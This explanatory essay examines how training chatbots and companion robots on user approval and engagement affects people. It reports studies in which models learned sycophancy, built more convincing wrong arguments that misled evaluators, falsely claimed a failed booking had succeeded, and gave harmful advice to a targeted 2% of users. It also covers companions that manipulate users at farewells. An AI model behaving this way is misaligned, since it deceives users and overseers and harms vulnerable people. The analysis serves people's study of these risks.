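Developers may also take people's trust in a robot as a sign that it is good. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tested how well trust follows performance. Participants followed a robot to a meeting room, where they expected to fill out a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot and, for some participants, made it first go to the wrong room or stop on the way, Research & Development World reports. Artificial smoke then filled the corridor, an alarm sounded, and the robot offered to lead the participants out.

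All 26 participants followed the robot, although half had just seen it perform badly. Some knew of a more direct exit. Because everyone followed, you could not tell from a person's following whether her robot had guided her well or badly. Robinette also tried a few variations, and over the whole series 37 of 42 people followed the robot, two waited and three used the marked exit. In one variation, described by The Daily Dot, the robot pointed six people towards a dark room with furniture blocking the entrance. Two went in, and two stayed beside the robot.

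The researchers suspect that the robot had become an "authority figure", according to the Georgia Tech Research Institute. Several participants mentioned its illuminated sign, which read "EMERGENCY GUIDE ROBOT". The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists the researchers' more ordinary explanations. The participants were students, who may trust technology more than most people do. They may not have believed the fire was real, or they may have followed the robot out of politeness or to complete the experiment. These possibilities make it hard to predict what people would do in a real fire. Whether people follow a robot is still a poor measure of its quality, because a polite or obedient person follows a bad robot as readily as a good one.

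People do not always trust robots too much. In the same team's computer simulations, people often lost much of their trust in a robot after a single mistake. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016) tested ways to regain that trust in a simulated office evacuation with 319 participants. The robot apologised, promised to do better, or gave people further reasons to trust it. Each approach worked when the robot used it while asking for trust again, but not immediately after the mistake. Apologising does not improve a robot's knowledge of the building, so a robot trained to get people to follow it could learn when to apologise without learning where the exits are.

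### Enjoyment, use and benefit

Enjoyment probably matters most for whether people use a robot at all, but these trials could hardly show that because other people arranged the sessions. Somebody fetched each child from the classroom, and an assistant carried the seal to each resident, so residents had about 26 of the 30 planned sessions with the seal and 24 with the toy. At home, people decide for themselves whether to switch a robot on, as they do with a companion chatbot. An older person who dislikes the robot will leave it off and miss its reminders to take their tablets.

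As a rough guide,

total benefit = number of sessions × average benefit of a session

Enjoyment can lead people to use a robot more often without changing how much each session helps them. As with longer chatbot sessions, the extra use increases the total effect, whether good or harmful. But a tutor that teaches 60% as much per session as another can still teach children more overall if they choose to use it twice as often. To compare how much two robots help, a developer therefore has to measure both how often people use them and how much they benefit from each session.

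## What happens when an assistant is trained on its users' approval?

Developers train a large language model in several stages before it supplies a robot's speech. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company starts with a pre-trained model, fine-tunes it on good replies written by people or other models, and then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals together. Some signals concern correctness or safety, and others whether users like the reply. The post is about sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them.

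In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model trained on people's judgements. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that such a model also picks up the weaknesses of those judgements, such as a preference for confident or long-winded answers.

The people who judge an assistant's responses have mostly been paid annotators working from written guidelines. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons for companies to use their users' reactions instead: they are free, they let a company adapt a chatbot to each person, and satisfied users are good for business.

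### Meta's experiment with hearts

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the chatbot to earn more hearts. Only about 0.1% of messages get one, so the researchers assembled a million examples in which a tenth of the replies had hearts. They used these to train a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart, given the conversation so far. On later conversations, the model scored a reply with a heart above a reply without one about 85% of the time.

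The researchers then trained three versions of the chatbot. All three used a helpfulness reward with a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward with a weight of 0.3, both learned from annotators. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" | Unsafe replies in a safety test |
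|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% | 11.4% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% | 12.8% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% | 12.7% |

The 28% rise is well supported, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 37%. The interval for the 9.7% rise is about 1% to 19%, and it is probably too narrow because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent, although one person may have sent dozens of them.

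Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, which are the uses closest to those of a companion robot.

The chatbot also began to say goodbye to people who weren't leaving. Users tend to leave a heart as they close a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. A heart-trained version answered one greeting by saying how nice the chat had been and wishing the user a wonderful day. The version with a weight of 0.3 sometimes said "bye" turn after turn, mostly when the user had typed something unclear. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. When a user said the day was going badly, the original ended its reply by asking what was on the user's mind. The reply that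 scored higher for hearts replaced this question with encouragement and a list of resources, though a lonely person might have preferred the question.

The goodbyes are the easiest fault to spot, but they probably explain little of the 28% increase. The share of messages containing "bye" rose by about 2 percentage points. If the extra goodbyes received hearts at twice the average rate, they raised the total by only about 2%. Other farewells would add something, but most of the increase presumably came from the warmer tone. A developer can remove surplus goodbyes fairly easily, but it is harder to decide how much cheerfulness is too much.

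Han and colleagues put the falls in helpfulness at 4% and 16%. Percentages of such a score mean little, because its zero point is arbitrary. The helpfulness model learned from pairs of answers, and in the standard version of that method, a difference of D between two scores predicts that annotators will prefer the higher-scoring answer with probability

1/(1 + e^(−D))

On this reading, the fall of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the original chatbot's answer about 56% of the time, and the fall of 0.07 means they would prefer it about 52% of the time. Either loss is small in a single message, though a companion may send thousands. The score predicts annotators' preferences, so nobody measured whether the users got less help.

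### The case for hearts

Han and colleagues argue that annotators following a company's guidelines may not share the priorities of the people who use the chatbot, and that hearts from real users are a practical substitute for a direct measure of satisfaction.

Meta chose hearts after comparing how several signals related to retention, meaning whether a new user was still active in the second week. When the share of replies with hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day, the odds of staying were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. But retention is itself a measure of use, so this comparison shows that people who leave hearts tend to come back, not whether they are better off.

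Han and colleagues' best evidence is that the reward model's scores predicted users' reactions. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from live users. Before releasing a version, Meta could therefore use the score to reject it if people would like it less. Han and colleagues recommend using the score this way only alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

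None of those ten versions had trained directly on the heart reward, so the 0.95 describes the reward model before any optimisation against it. The model still correctly predicted more hearts in the two heart-trained versions, where its average score rose by about 18% and 33% and real hearts rose by 10% and 28%. Hearts were still on the rising side of the overoptimisation curve, but the helpfulness score was already falling, so hearts were an incomplete measure of help even though the reward model predicted them well. Han and colleagues found that the model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones and expected it to improve only tone and style.

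### GPT-4o in April 2025

Meta's researchers were looking for side effects, whereas OpenAI discovered a similar problem after a release. On Thursday 24 April 2025, it began updating GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

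OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. In a more specific account published on 2 May, the company said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

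This was an early assessment, and neither account compares the model with and without the thumbs signal. The episode is therefore weaker evidence about the cause than Meta's experiment, in which only the weight on hearts differed. It is better evidence about how such a model gets through a company's checks.

The model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of replies, and how they used the product. Thumbs ratings were now also part of the reward, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in this trial whether or not it gave good advice. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions, and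 later called this the wrong decision.

Afterwards, OpenAI said that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and would block a launch over personality or honesty problems, even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give its experts' impressions more weight and to consider adding a trial for volunteers. In its first account, OpenAI had promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

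These plans mostly concern how to catch a sycophantic model. The LessWrong commentary *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* complains that OpenAI never said it would stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward and keep them only for assessment. The complaint is fair, though OpenAI had a reason to keep the signal, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. Long-term satisfaction should be harder to win with flattery than an immediate thumbs-up, but a person can stay satisfied for a long time with a companion that never disagrees.

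### More convincing wrong answers

People can spot flattery if they look for it, but Wen and colleagues asked whether training on approval can also make mistakes harder to see. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program. The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, using a reward model based either on people's general preferences between chatbots or on judgements of this kind of argument. The programming model earned reward if its program passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

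The 35 readers and 10 programmers then judged the results. The readers had three minutes per question, and the programmers had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody told them which answers came from the model after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
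|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved of the models more often, but the models were hardly any more accurate. When the reward was based on similar arguments, readers made the wrong judgement 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

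The trained reading model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and included more convincing made-up evidence, such as statistics. The untrained model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which made the error easier to notice. The programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but often passed the few tests a person had time to write.

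The flawed reward is the likely cause, because when Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. The researchers also checked that people weren't making less effort. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code.

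The models had only about 7 billion parameters, and the reading task required them to defend their answers. A companion robot asked about the weather has less reason to argue for its answer. But an older man who asks his robot whether two of his medicines are safe together may have less patience and knowledge than these evaluators, and may have no one to check whether the answer he approves is correct.

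### Singling out susceptible users

A model normally has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so an annotator's weaknesses matter only if they are common. A companion has much more information about its user, so weaknesses particular to that user could matter too. Williams and colleagues tested this possibility, using a language model to play the users.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to behave safely. After each round of conversations, they collected simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, trained the chatbot on them, and ran another round. In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for people tempted by things like drugs or theft. In another, it tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and the user could not see the failure. Other users asked about politics or wanted advice on whether to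 try something harmful for the first time.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The booking assistant learned to say falsely that the booking had gone through, or to discourage the trip with remarks such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" The AI therapist learned to encourage drug use when users rewarded it for doing so.

Not every user wants such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues also ran the therapy setting with only 2% of users rewarding it. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background and gave them harmful advice, while still advising the others properly. If 98 users in 100 reward honest advice and 2 reward encouragement, a chatbot that is honest with everyone pleases 98 of them, but one that can tell the groups apart can please all 100. Telling them apart earns more reward however small the minority is, as long as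 the chatbot learns the difference during training.

In the first versions of this experiment, the descriptions of susceptible users implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The effect did not depend on this wording, since other differences between the groups produced it just as well.

A developer might easily miss the problem. More than a third of random samples of 50 conversations would include none of the susceptible 2% of users. The chatbot also scored the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training, presumably because the test questions did not come from anyone like those users.

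Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to stop the therapist's harmful advice, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking setting, though, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of them, which the other model was less likely to flag.

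All the users in these experiments were simulated, and they rewarded the harmful strategies. In one setting, trying something harmful put users in a good mood and improved their later ratings, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. The results show that this kind of training can produce targeted harm, but not how often it does. They also show that a success rate averaged over all users is an unsafe way to judge a companion, since the loneliest users may be both the easiest to identify and the most willing to reward it.

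### What sycophantic advice does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with human participants. The researchers first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

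In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in such a quarrel and read either a reply that took their side or one that agreed with the forum. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model for eight turns. Some used a model that the researchers had made sycophantic, which endorsed people about as often as commercial models do, and the others used a non-sycophantic one.

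| Experiment | Belief in being right, after sycophantic advice | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or a neutral style | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, with advice labelled as human or AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants still preferred the sycophantic advice. The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which covers the first and last of these experiments, reports that people rated the quality of the sycophantic advice 9% higher in both. They also trusted it more and were more willing to use the model again. A company that trained on these ratings would reward advice that made people less inclined to apologise.

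The effects on belief and willingness to repair were much the same whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI. This suggests that making an assistant sound less warm would not prevent the effects of sycophancy. These effects may have occurred because the sycophantic model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

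The live experiment is the most realistic, but its results are harder to interpret. Nobody knows who was in the right in those conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Participants were randomly assigned to a model, so the two groups were probably about equally in the right to begin with. The difference between them therefore came from the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show which group judged itself more accurately. No group thought the quarrel over alone, so part of the gap may have come from the critical model making people doubt themselves. The researchers also measured what people intended to do straight after one conversation, and some may have apologised the next day anyway.

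Critics have also questioned the comparison with human judgement. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University responded in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. According to the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), Meng calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product of reinforcement signals" from users. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng's team agrees that any single human baseline is imperfect. People use the same system as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, and they expect different amounts of agreement from each. Strangers on Reddit may well be harsher than a good friend would be. This makes the 51% a less certain measure of excess agreement, but it doesn't affect the comparison between people randomly assigned to different advice.

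The paper's rates also do not describe models released in 2026. Although it appeared in *Science* in March 2026, it tested older models such as GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family. A more recent review, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, cites a 2025 analysis by Moore and colleagues of chats with users who had come to harm. Chatbots behaved sycophantically in more than 70% of the messages. Because the analysis covered this group, its figure is not an estimate for new models or typical users either.

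### Do users know best?

The best reason to learn from users is that they know what they wanted. An annotator cannot tell, for example, whether a widower wanted advice about his son or only wanted to complain about him. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* describes two ways to learn from more than heart or thumb ratings. In one, the model rewrites an unsatisfactory reply based on what the user says next. In the other, a reward model uses the user's long-term history. Both did better than strong alternatives at following instructions and suiting the individual user. A remark such as "no, I meant the train on Sunday" is much more informative than a missing heart, because it identifies the mistake.

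Hearts are a poor measure even of what users themselves want. In Meta's data, a reply without a heart counted as 0, and about 999 in 1,000 live messages have none. A clear answer to a question about tablets counted the same as a useless one if the user read it and left no heart. The reward model therefore learned what people like when they leave hearts, which is often at emotional moments or at the end of a chat.

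Users cannot judge some things when they react. The person with the failed booking did not know that it had failed. Cheng's participants knew whether they liked the advice, but each saw only one kind and could not yet know how it would affect a friendship. Their ratings may have accurately reflected a pleasant conversation.

Paid experts would not necessarily have done better. Wen's evaluators had relevant experience and a financial incentive to be right, yet training the model led them to accept many more wrong answers. The correct answers in the reading task came from several people working without a time limit, which suggests that extra time and independent checking matter more than whether the judge is a user or an expert. I expect users to be better judges of whether a reply was relevant or its tone was welcome, but a developer needs someone who can check whether it was true.

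This division matters more when the assistant learns a user's history. The details that help a companion infer that a man wants to talk about his late wife can also help it infer that he will reward anything that keeps him from feeling alone. An annotator who rates one anonymous reply cannot supply knowledge of what a particular user wants, but is also much harder to exploit.

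## Do companions built to hold attention serve the people who use them?

Few users leave a heart or a rating, but a company can measure how long the user stayed in every conversation. Two companies have published accounts of how they trained companion chatbots for engagement, meaning how much and how often people use them.

### Chai's reward for keeping people talking

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with characters that play friends, mentors or figures from fiction. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) argue that the critical thing to optimise in such a chatbot is how engaging and entertaining it is. Paying annotators to label replies would have been slow and expensive, so they measured engagement from user behaviour, labelling a reply a success if the user sent at least K more messages and a failure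 if not. The best value they found was K = 2, which makes the first eight replies in a ten-reply conversation successes and the last two failures.

They trained a reward model on these labels but left the chatbot unchanged. For each message, the chatbot wrote four replies and the app sent the one with the highest predicted engagement. This is the best-of-n method from the overoptimisation experiments, with n = 4. Choosing from 16 replies instead of 4 made conversations about 14% longer but took four times as much computing.

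Irvine and colleagues emphasise that conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30% in tests on groups of at least 10,000 new users. They suggest in their summary that the longer conversations produced the higher retention, but the two figures come from different tests. The retention test lasted 30 days and compared three reward models with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention on day 30 |
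|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have a margin of error of about 4.5 points and are relative, so a 30% rise could mean that 13 users in 100 were still there instead of 10. Even so, the version with the longest conversations gained the least retention. Asking for a different reply is a sign of dissatisfaction, and avoiding such requests improved retention more than lengthening conversations did. Conversation length and return visits both measure engagement, but a developer who assumes that they rise together may choose the wrong model.

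Star ratings were less useful. About 84% of the rated replies received the maximum four stars, and a reward model trained to predict four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length.

The labels also treat the end of any conversation as a failure of the last reply. Suppose a woman writes that she is going to bed. A reply wishing her good night counts as a failure if she then puts her phone down, while a reply saying the chatbot has one more thing to tell her counts as a success if she sends two more messages to find out what it is. The app compares replies to the same message, so a reward model that had learned this pattern would select the second reply. Irvine and colleagues did not examine farewells, so their results don't show whether their reward model learned it.

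### Meta's fifteen versions

Meta lets people create AI characters and share them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 successive versions of the model behind these characters. They define their goal as improving the breadth and depth of engagement, which they measure in tests lasting a week:

breadth = average share of the test periods in which a user was active

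depth = total use ÷ number of people who used it at all

Neither number could serve directly as a reward for a single reply, so Meta asked trained annotators to chat with the characters or read past conversations and rank pairs of replies by how engaging they were. Meta then trained a reward model on these rankings. Other models predicted what users would do, such as whether they would answer within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. Meta used these predictions only to help select good replies for the chatbot to imitate, because it found them too easy to game as a reward in reinforcement learning.

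After the public launch in July 2024, seven of the eight new versions increased engagement, with the largest gains being 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Version 12 left breadth unchanged and reduced depth by 2.9%. Before its release, the reward model had scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations, above the normal range of 50% to 65%. On conversations collected inside Meta, the figure was only 43.7%. Version 12 also used far more emojis. Meta had optimised past the point where the reward model was reliable, which is broadly consistent with the overoptimisation curves. It now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning.

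This safeguard keeps the reward model in line with engagement, but it cannot help if engagement is a poor measure of what people need. Meta also tracked other qualities, and several improved. Needless refusals in users' conversations fell from over 20% to under 5%, and the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% between versions 2 and 8. But none of the reported measures covers users' sleep, friendships or loneliness, and a week would be too short to see much change in them.

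### What happens when a user says goodbye

A farewell is a good place to look for the effects of an engagement target, because the user has just said that she wants to stop. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first measured how often people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, between 11% and 23% contained a farewell. The share rose above half in some of the longest ones, so the most engaged users are the most likely to say that they are leaving.

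The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and said goodbye. The researchers ran 200 of these conversations per app, and two raters judged whether the companion's answer to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative. Some companions complained that the user was leaving too soon or claimed to need the user. Others offered a secret or a selfie as a reason to stay, demanded an answer, or described physically holding the user back. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, an app designed for well-being, had no manipulative answers. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps, and the average for all six is 31%.

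De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a farewell and received one of six replies at random. They could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Average further time (seconds) | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
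| An ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.23 |
| "I exist solely for you", with a plea to stay | 42 | 0.93 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 | 0.98 |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 55 | 1.46 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 |
| One more thing to say before the user goes | 98 | 3.60 |

All five replies kept people longer than the ordinary goodbye did. De Freitas and colleagues report up to 14 times more engagement, but that ratio is large because people who got an ordinary goodbye wrote almost nothing. The most effective reply kept people about 80 seconds longer.

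Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", while anger led people to write more messages and words without staying longer. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the increase. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In 75% of them, the participant said again that they were leaving, and in 43% they answered politely, sometimes reassuring Jessie. In the model of impulse and considered preference, these replies raise the chance that a user continues after she has had enough.

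The experiment was partly artificial because participants were following instructions when they said goodbye at the end of a paid session, so Jessie was not keeping them from anything they had planned. They had also known her for only 15 minutes, and guilt might matter more after a year.

These tactics can also drive users away. In the paper's last experiment, they made people feel more manipulated, more inclined to stop using the app and more likely to criticise it to others. Needy and coercive replies provoked these reactions most strongly. A company that watched for complaints might therefore drop the arm-grabbing replies and keep the "one more thing" replies, which held people longest.

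### Companions that resist a break-up

Ending a relationship with a companion is harder than logging off for the night. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared extracts from their chats. Participants described companions that ended each turn with another question, repeatedly asked whether the user really loved them, and acted jealous of human partners. One woman had decided to delete her app after her exams, but her companion's farewell made her doubt the decision. Another said her AI boyfriend would block her after a quarrel, and that she used up her free messages winning him back and then had to pay.

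In the most serious case, a companion threatened suicide when a woman broke up with him. This frightened her even though she knew he was not real, and it put her off trying another AI relationship.

Chen and Hiniker conclude that these products are designed to hold on to their users through what they call "relationship-based deceptive patterns". The interviews are good evidence that such behaviour occurs and of how it feels, but they cannot show how common it is, because the researchers recruited through Reddit, RedNote and Discord and contacted some people who had posted publicly about their companions. Participants also described benefits. One man said that hearing his companion say it was autistic like him helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid.

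Physical toys can behave similarly. In 2025 tests of AI toys by the American consumer group PIRG, the small talking robot Miko 3 seemed upset when the user wanted to stop. Many adults in De Freitas's experiment were polite to a chatbot they had just met. A young child whose parents have told her to comfort sad friends may find it even harder to walk away.

### Training, instructions or imitation?

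The evidence that companies made their chatbots clingy by rewarding them for engagement is weaker than it looks. A chatbot might also cling because its instructions describe a clingy character, or because it imitates the way people write.

De Freitas and colleagues point to Flourish, whose owner is a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time. They did not find it resisting users' goodbyes, which shows that a companion doesn't have to. But Flourish presumably also gives its model different instructions, and may use a different model, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of a reward.

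Chai doesn't fit the training explanation well. It had published a method that rewarded continued conversation, yet it had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells of the five commercial apps. The company may have changed its method between 2023 and the audit. Still, if rewards for long conversations were the main cause, one would expect Chai to rank higher.

Instructions clearly explain some cases. Another user had based the companion that threatened suicide on a mentally ill character from a book. A model that follows character descriptions faithfully, which Meta counts as an improvement, could write such a threat even if it was never rewarded for keeping users in a conversation. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the auditors also talked to popular characters, some of which may have had possessive personalities from the start.

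Popularity can act as a kind of selection, though. If possessive characters keep people chatting longer and an app displays its most-used characters first, new users will meet more possessive characters. In John and colleagues' theory, the characters would be the agents and the app's ranking would be the regulator. The company could then end up with possessive companions even if it never trained a model on engagement.

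As for imitation, hosts usually say "leaving already?" out of courtesy, and the phrase will appear many times in the human writing a model is trained on. The reply in which Jessie grabs the user's arm reads like online role-play. A chatbot can also copy its own earlier messages. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that their reward model scored, so the chatbot could not be rewarded for using them. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, which they attribute to the model imitating the conversation so far. Clinging might build up in the same way.

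A company could separate these causes by giving the same characters to its model before and after engagement training, and comparing how the two versions answer farewells. None of these studies did this. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because rewriting a character's description will not remove a habit the model learned from its reward.

### Are the users better off?

Many users think their companions serve them well. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about AI companions and extracted 11,245 benefits and 10,852 harms that people described. One person felt anxious whenever they were away from their AI boyfriend, but felt bad while talking to him because he was fake. Signs of disruption to daily life were relatively common when the companion acted as a coach (25%) or a guardian (19%), so companions that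 aren't romantic can cause problems too. The totals don't show whether companions do more good than harm, because people without strong feelings about their chatbot rarely write about it.

Experiments give better evidence about causes. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching videos. They attribute the benefit to feeling heard. In one part of the research, 314 people talked to a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day for a week. Because the session length was fixed, there was nothing to gain by prolonging a conversation, so the result supports companionship in limited amounts but provides little evidence about a product that keeps people for as long as it can.

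In 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI reported a four-week randomised trial with 981 people. They assigned participants to a text chatbot or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Voice at first seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Heavier use also went with more loneliness, more dependence and less time with other people. This last finding is a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum, but it is often quoted as the result of a randomised trial. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one made people lonelier than they would otherwise have been.

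According to Chen and Hiniker, a more recent randomised experiment by Jiaming Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that, for some groups of people, investing in a relationship with an AI companion takes time and energy away from human relationships.

Correlations between companion use and loneliness are hard to interpret because lonely people have more reason to use a companion. In an invented town of 1,000 people, 200 are lonely. Half of the lonely people use a companion, and so do 80 of the other 800. Suppose the companion cures a fifth of its lonely users and harms nobody.

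| | People | Lonely before | Lonely after | Share lonely after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 180 | 100 | 80 | 44% |
| Non-users | 820 | 100 | 100 | 12% |

A survey taken afterwards would find users more than three times as likely to be lonely, although the companion had helped 20 people.

Following the same people over time and adjusting for how they felt at the start removes part of this problem. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and those who did reported lower well-being, even after adjusting for their earlier well-being. The same held for people who used chatbots for companionship or confided in them more.

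Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the link to reduced human contact. People who scored one standard deviation higher on intensity of use spent less time with others in person, by 0.17 standard deviations. Each standard deviation of contact went with 0.14 to 0.15 more well-being. Multiplying the two gives the size of this route:

0.17 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02 standard deviations

This is a very small difference for one person. It might still matter across millions of users, but only if the chatbot causes it, and the study doesn't establish that it does. The researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey, alongside chatbot use and well-being. Someone whose friends moved away between the surveys might see fewer people, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more, and the figures would look the same. The results are also less certain because about 63% of participants did not return for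 the second survey, and heavy users and people with higher well-being were the least likely to return. Zhang and colleagues corrected for the differences they could measure, but they could not know how the missing people would have answered.

The findings on loneliness and on displacement are compatible. Fifteen minutes with a chatbot can make an evening less lonely, while several hours every evening can crowd out friends who would have helped more over a year. I think the evidence for the first effect is stronger, but it comes mostly from short studies, and training a product for engagement is an attempt to move people from brief use towards hours every evening.

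### Approval and attention pull in opposite directions

Meta's chatbot trained to earn hearts said goodbye to people who weren't leaving and asked fewer questions. The companions in the farewell and break-up studies answer a goodbye with a reason to stay and repeatedly end their turns with a question. Meta's experiment shows that the reward for hearts caused the goodbyes, but no study has shown that a reward for engagement caused the companions' behaviour. Still, the two rewards favour opposite behaviour. Users tend to give a thumbs-up, like a heart, at the end of a conversation, which Nie and colleagues call "ending bias". A reward for approval therefore favours replies that sound like an ending, whereas Chai labels the replies just before an ending as failures.

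When the woman in the earlier example writes that she is going to bed, a warm good night is the sort of reply that earns a heart, but in the experiment with Jessie it drew far fewer further messages than "one more thing". A chatbot trained on hearts would therefore learn to let her go, while one trained on messages would learn to keep her talking. She needs the good night if she has to be up at six, but another ten minutes of talk might do her good if she is going to bed early because nobody has spoken to her all day. A developer could add the two rewards together, but no choice of weights would distinguish between these situations.

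## Can a robot treat approval as evidence of the goal?

A robot could try to tell those evenings apart by treating the woman's reactions as evidence of what she wants, instead of as something to maximise. Her smile, her correction and even the reward that a designer wrote would all count as evidence. The robot would still choose the action it expects to help her most, but it would base that expectation on this evidence and remain uncertain about what she wants.

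### How much does a smile prove?

Suppose the robot is considering whether to suggest a walk, and starts with a probability of 0.5 that the suggestion serves her goals. She smiles with probability 0.7 if it does and 0.5 if it doesn't, because she is polite. After one smile, Bayes' rule gives

P(serves her goals | smile) = (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.58

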